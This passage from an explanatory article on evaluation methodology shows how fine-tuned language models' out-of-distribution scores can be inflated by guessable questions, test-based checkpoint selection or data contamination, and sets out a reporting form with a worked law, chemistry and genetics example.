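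| Method | ID, all | OOD, all | OOD, yes/no | OOD, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Random guesses, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| First choice forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 |
| Penalty, tuned on other answers | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty, tuned on all answers | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 |

Random guessing scored higher on yes/no questions than every published method in the comparison, the best of which reached 72.8%. The strong penalty in the last row raised the overall OOD score by 16.6 points, but it raised accuracy on "other" questions, which are hard to guess, by only about 0.2 points. It also lowered accuracy on ID questions by more than ten points. The weaker penalty did better on "other" questions and lowered ID accuracy less, so choosing by the overall OOD score meant choosing the worse setting.

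The usual check did not reveal the loss. Researchers typically retrained their method on the older dataset, where answers are more balanced, and reported that score as ID performance. With the strong penalty, the retrained model lost only 2.7 points, but it was not the model with the high OOD score and had been trained on different data.

If a paper names no validation data, reports the "best checkpoint" for each test, or uses different settings for different OOD tests without a reason, its authors may well have used the test to choose a checkpoint or settings. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, openly kept the checkpoint with the best average on the tests they reported. It also helps to check whether the ID score comes from a retrained model, whether a gain comes almost entirely from questions that are easy to guess, and how many variants the authors tried, which papers often leave out.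 None of these details proves misuse, but each is a reason to ask what choices the authors made and what data they based them on.

The safest approach is to choose the checkpoint and settings on held-out questions from the fine-tuning data, then score the test once. The chosen model may not be the best on OOD data, but its test score is a fair estimate of its OOD performance. An evaluator could also choose on 15 MMLU subjects and report the other 42, as long as related subjects, such as the two in psychology, stay on the same side of the split.

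Another way to choose a model would be to predict its OOD accuracy from the test questions without their answers. *ODP-Bench* compares ten such prediction methods on 29 image and text datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well when the shift was artificial damage to pictures, such as blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts. That makes them a poor basis for choosing a model for new exam subjects.

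### A reporting form

A report on a multi-subject test needs the following entries:

- **Reference data:** the dataset and the stage of training.
- **Division:** how the evaluator divided the test, and whether that was before or after seeing results.
- **Distance:** how far each subject lies from the reference data, by a named measure.
- **Exposure:** copies found in each subject, and which training data the evaluator searched.
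- **Effects:** the change in each subject, with an interval.
- **Weights:** how the subjects were combined, and why.
- **Choices:** every checkpoint, setting or prompt selected, the number of alternatives, and the data used to select it.

A bad report of the invented exam in law, chemistry and genetics could consist of one sentence: "Our fine-tuning method improves out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.3 points across three subjects." That is the correct macro-average, but a reader cannot tell from it that law got worse, that the micro-average change is close to zero, or what the subjects are supposed to be OOD from.

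In the good report, the reference data are the 5,000 school biology questions used for fine-tuning. The evaluator divided the exam by its subject labels before seeing any results, and measured distance with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives held-out biology questions a score of 0.15.

| | Law | Chemistry | Genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,500 | 150 | 100 |
| Distance from the fine-tuning data | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
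| Reworded copies in the fine-tuning data | 0 found | 0 found | 21 |
| Copies in the pre-training data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Answers fixed, broken | 68, 83 | 12, 3 | 9, 1 |
| Change in points (95% interval) | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.6) | +6.0 (+1.0 to +11.0) | +8.0 (+2.0 to +14.0) |

Genetics is nearly as close to the fine-tuning data as biology is. Of the nine genetics answers that fine-tuning corrected, six are to questions with reworded copies in that data. On the 79 genetics questions without such copies, the gain is 2.5 points, with an interval from −2.4 to +7.5. The genetics gain, the largest on the exam, is therefore poor evidence about performance on OOD data. Without genetics, the macro-average gain is 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.1 to +5.1.

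The evaluator had planned to give the subjects equal weight, to use Holm's correction, and to call a subject unharmed only if its whole interval lay above −2 points. The developer had picked the best of ten checkpoints on 500 held-out biology questions and trained the model once. The written result could then read:

Fine-tuning on school biology questions had no clear effect on accuracy in law and chemistry, the two OOD subjects. Their equal-weight average rose by 2.5 points (95% interval −0.1 to +5.1). Chemistry accuracy rose by 6.0 points, but the gain is not significant after correcting for testing three subjects. Law accuracy fell by 1.0 point, and the true loss could be more than 2 points. Genetics accuracy rose by 8.0 points, but we exclude it from the OOD result because 21 of its 100 questions have reworded copies in the fine-tuning data. We chose the checkpoint without using the exam.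 The intervals account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs. We could not search the pre-training data.
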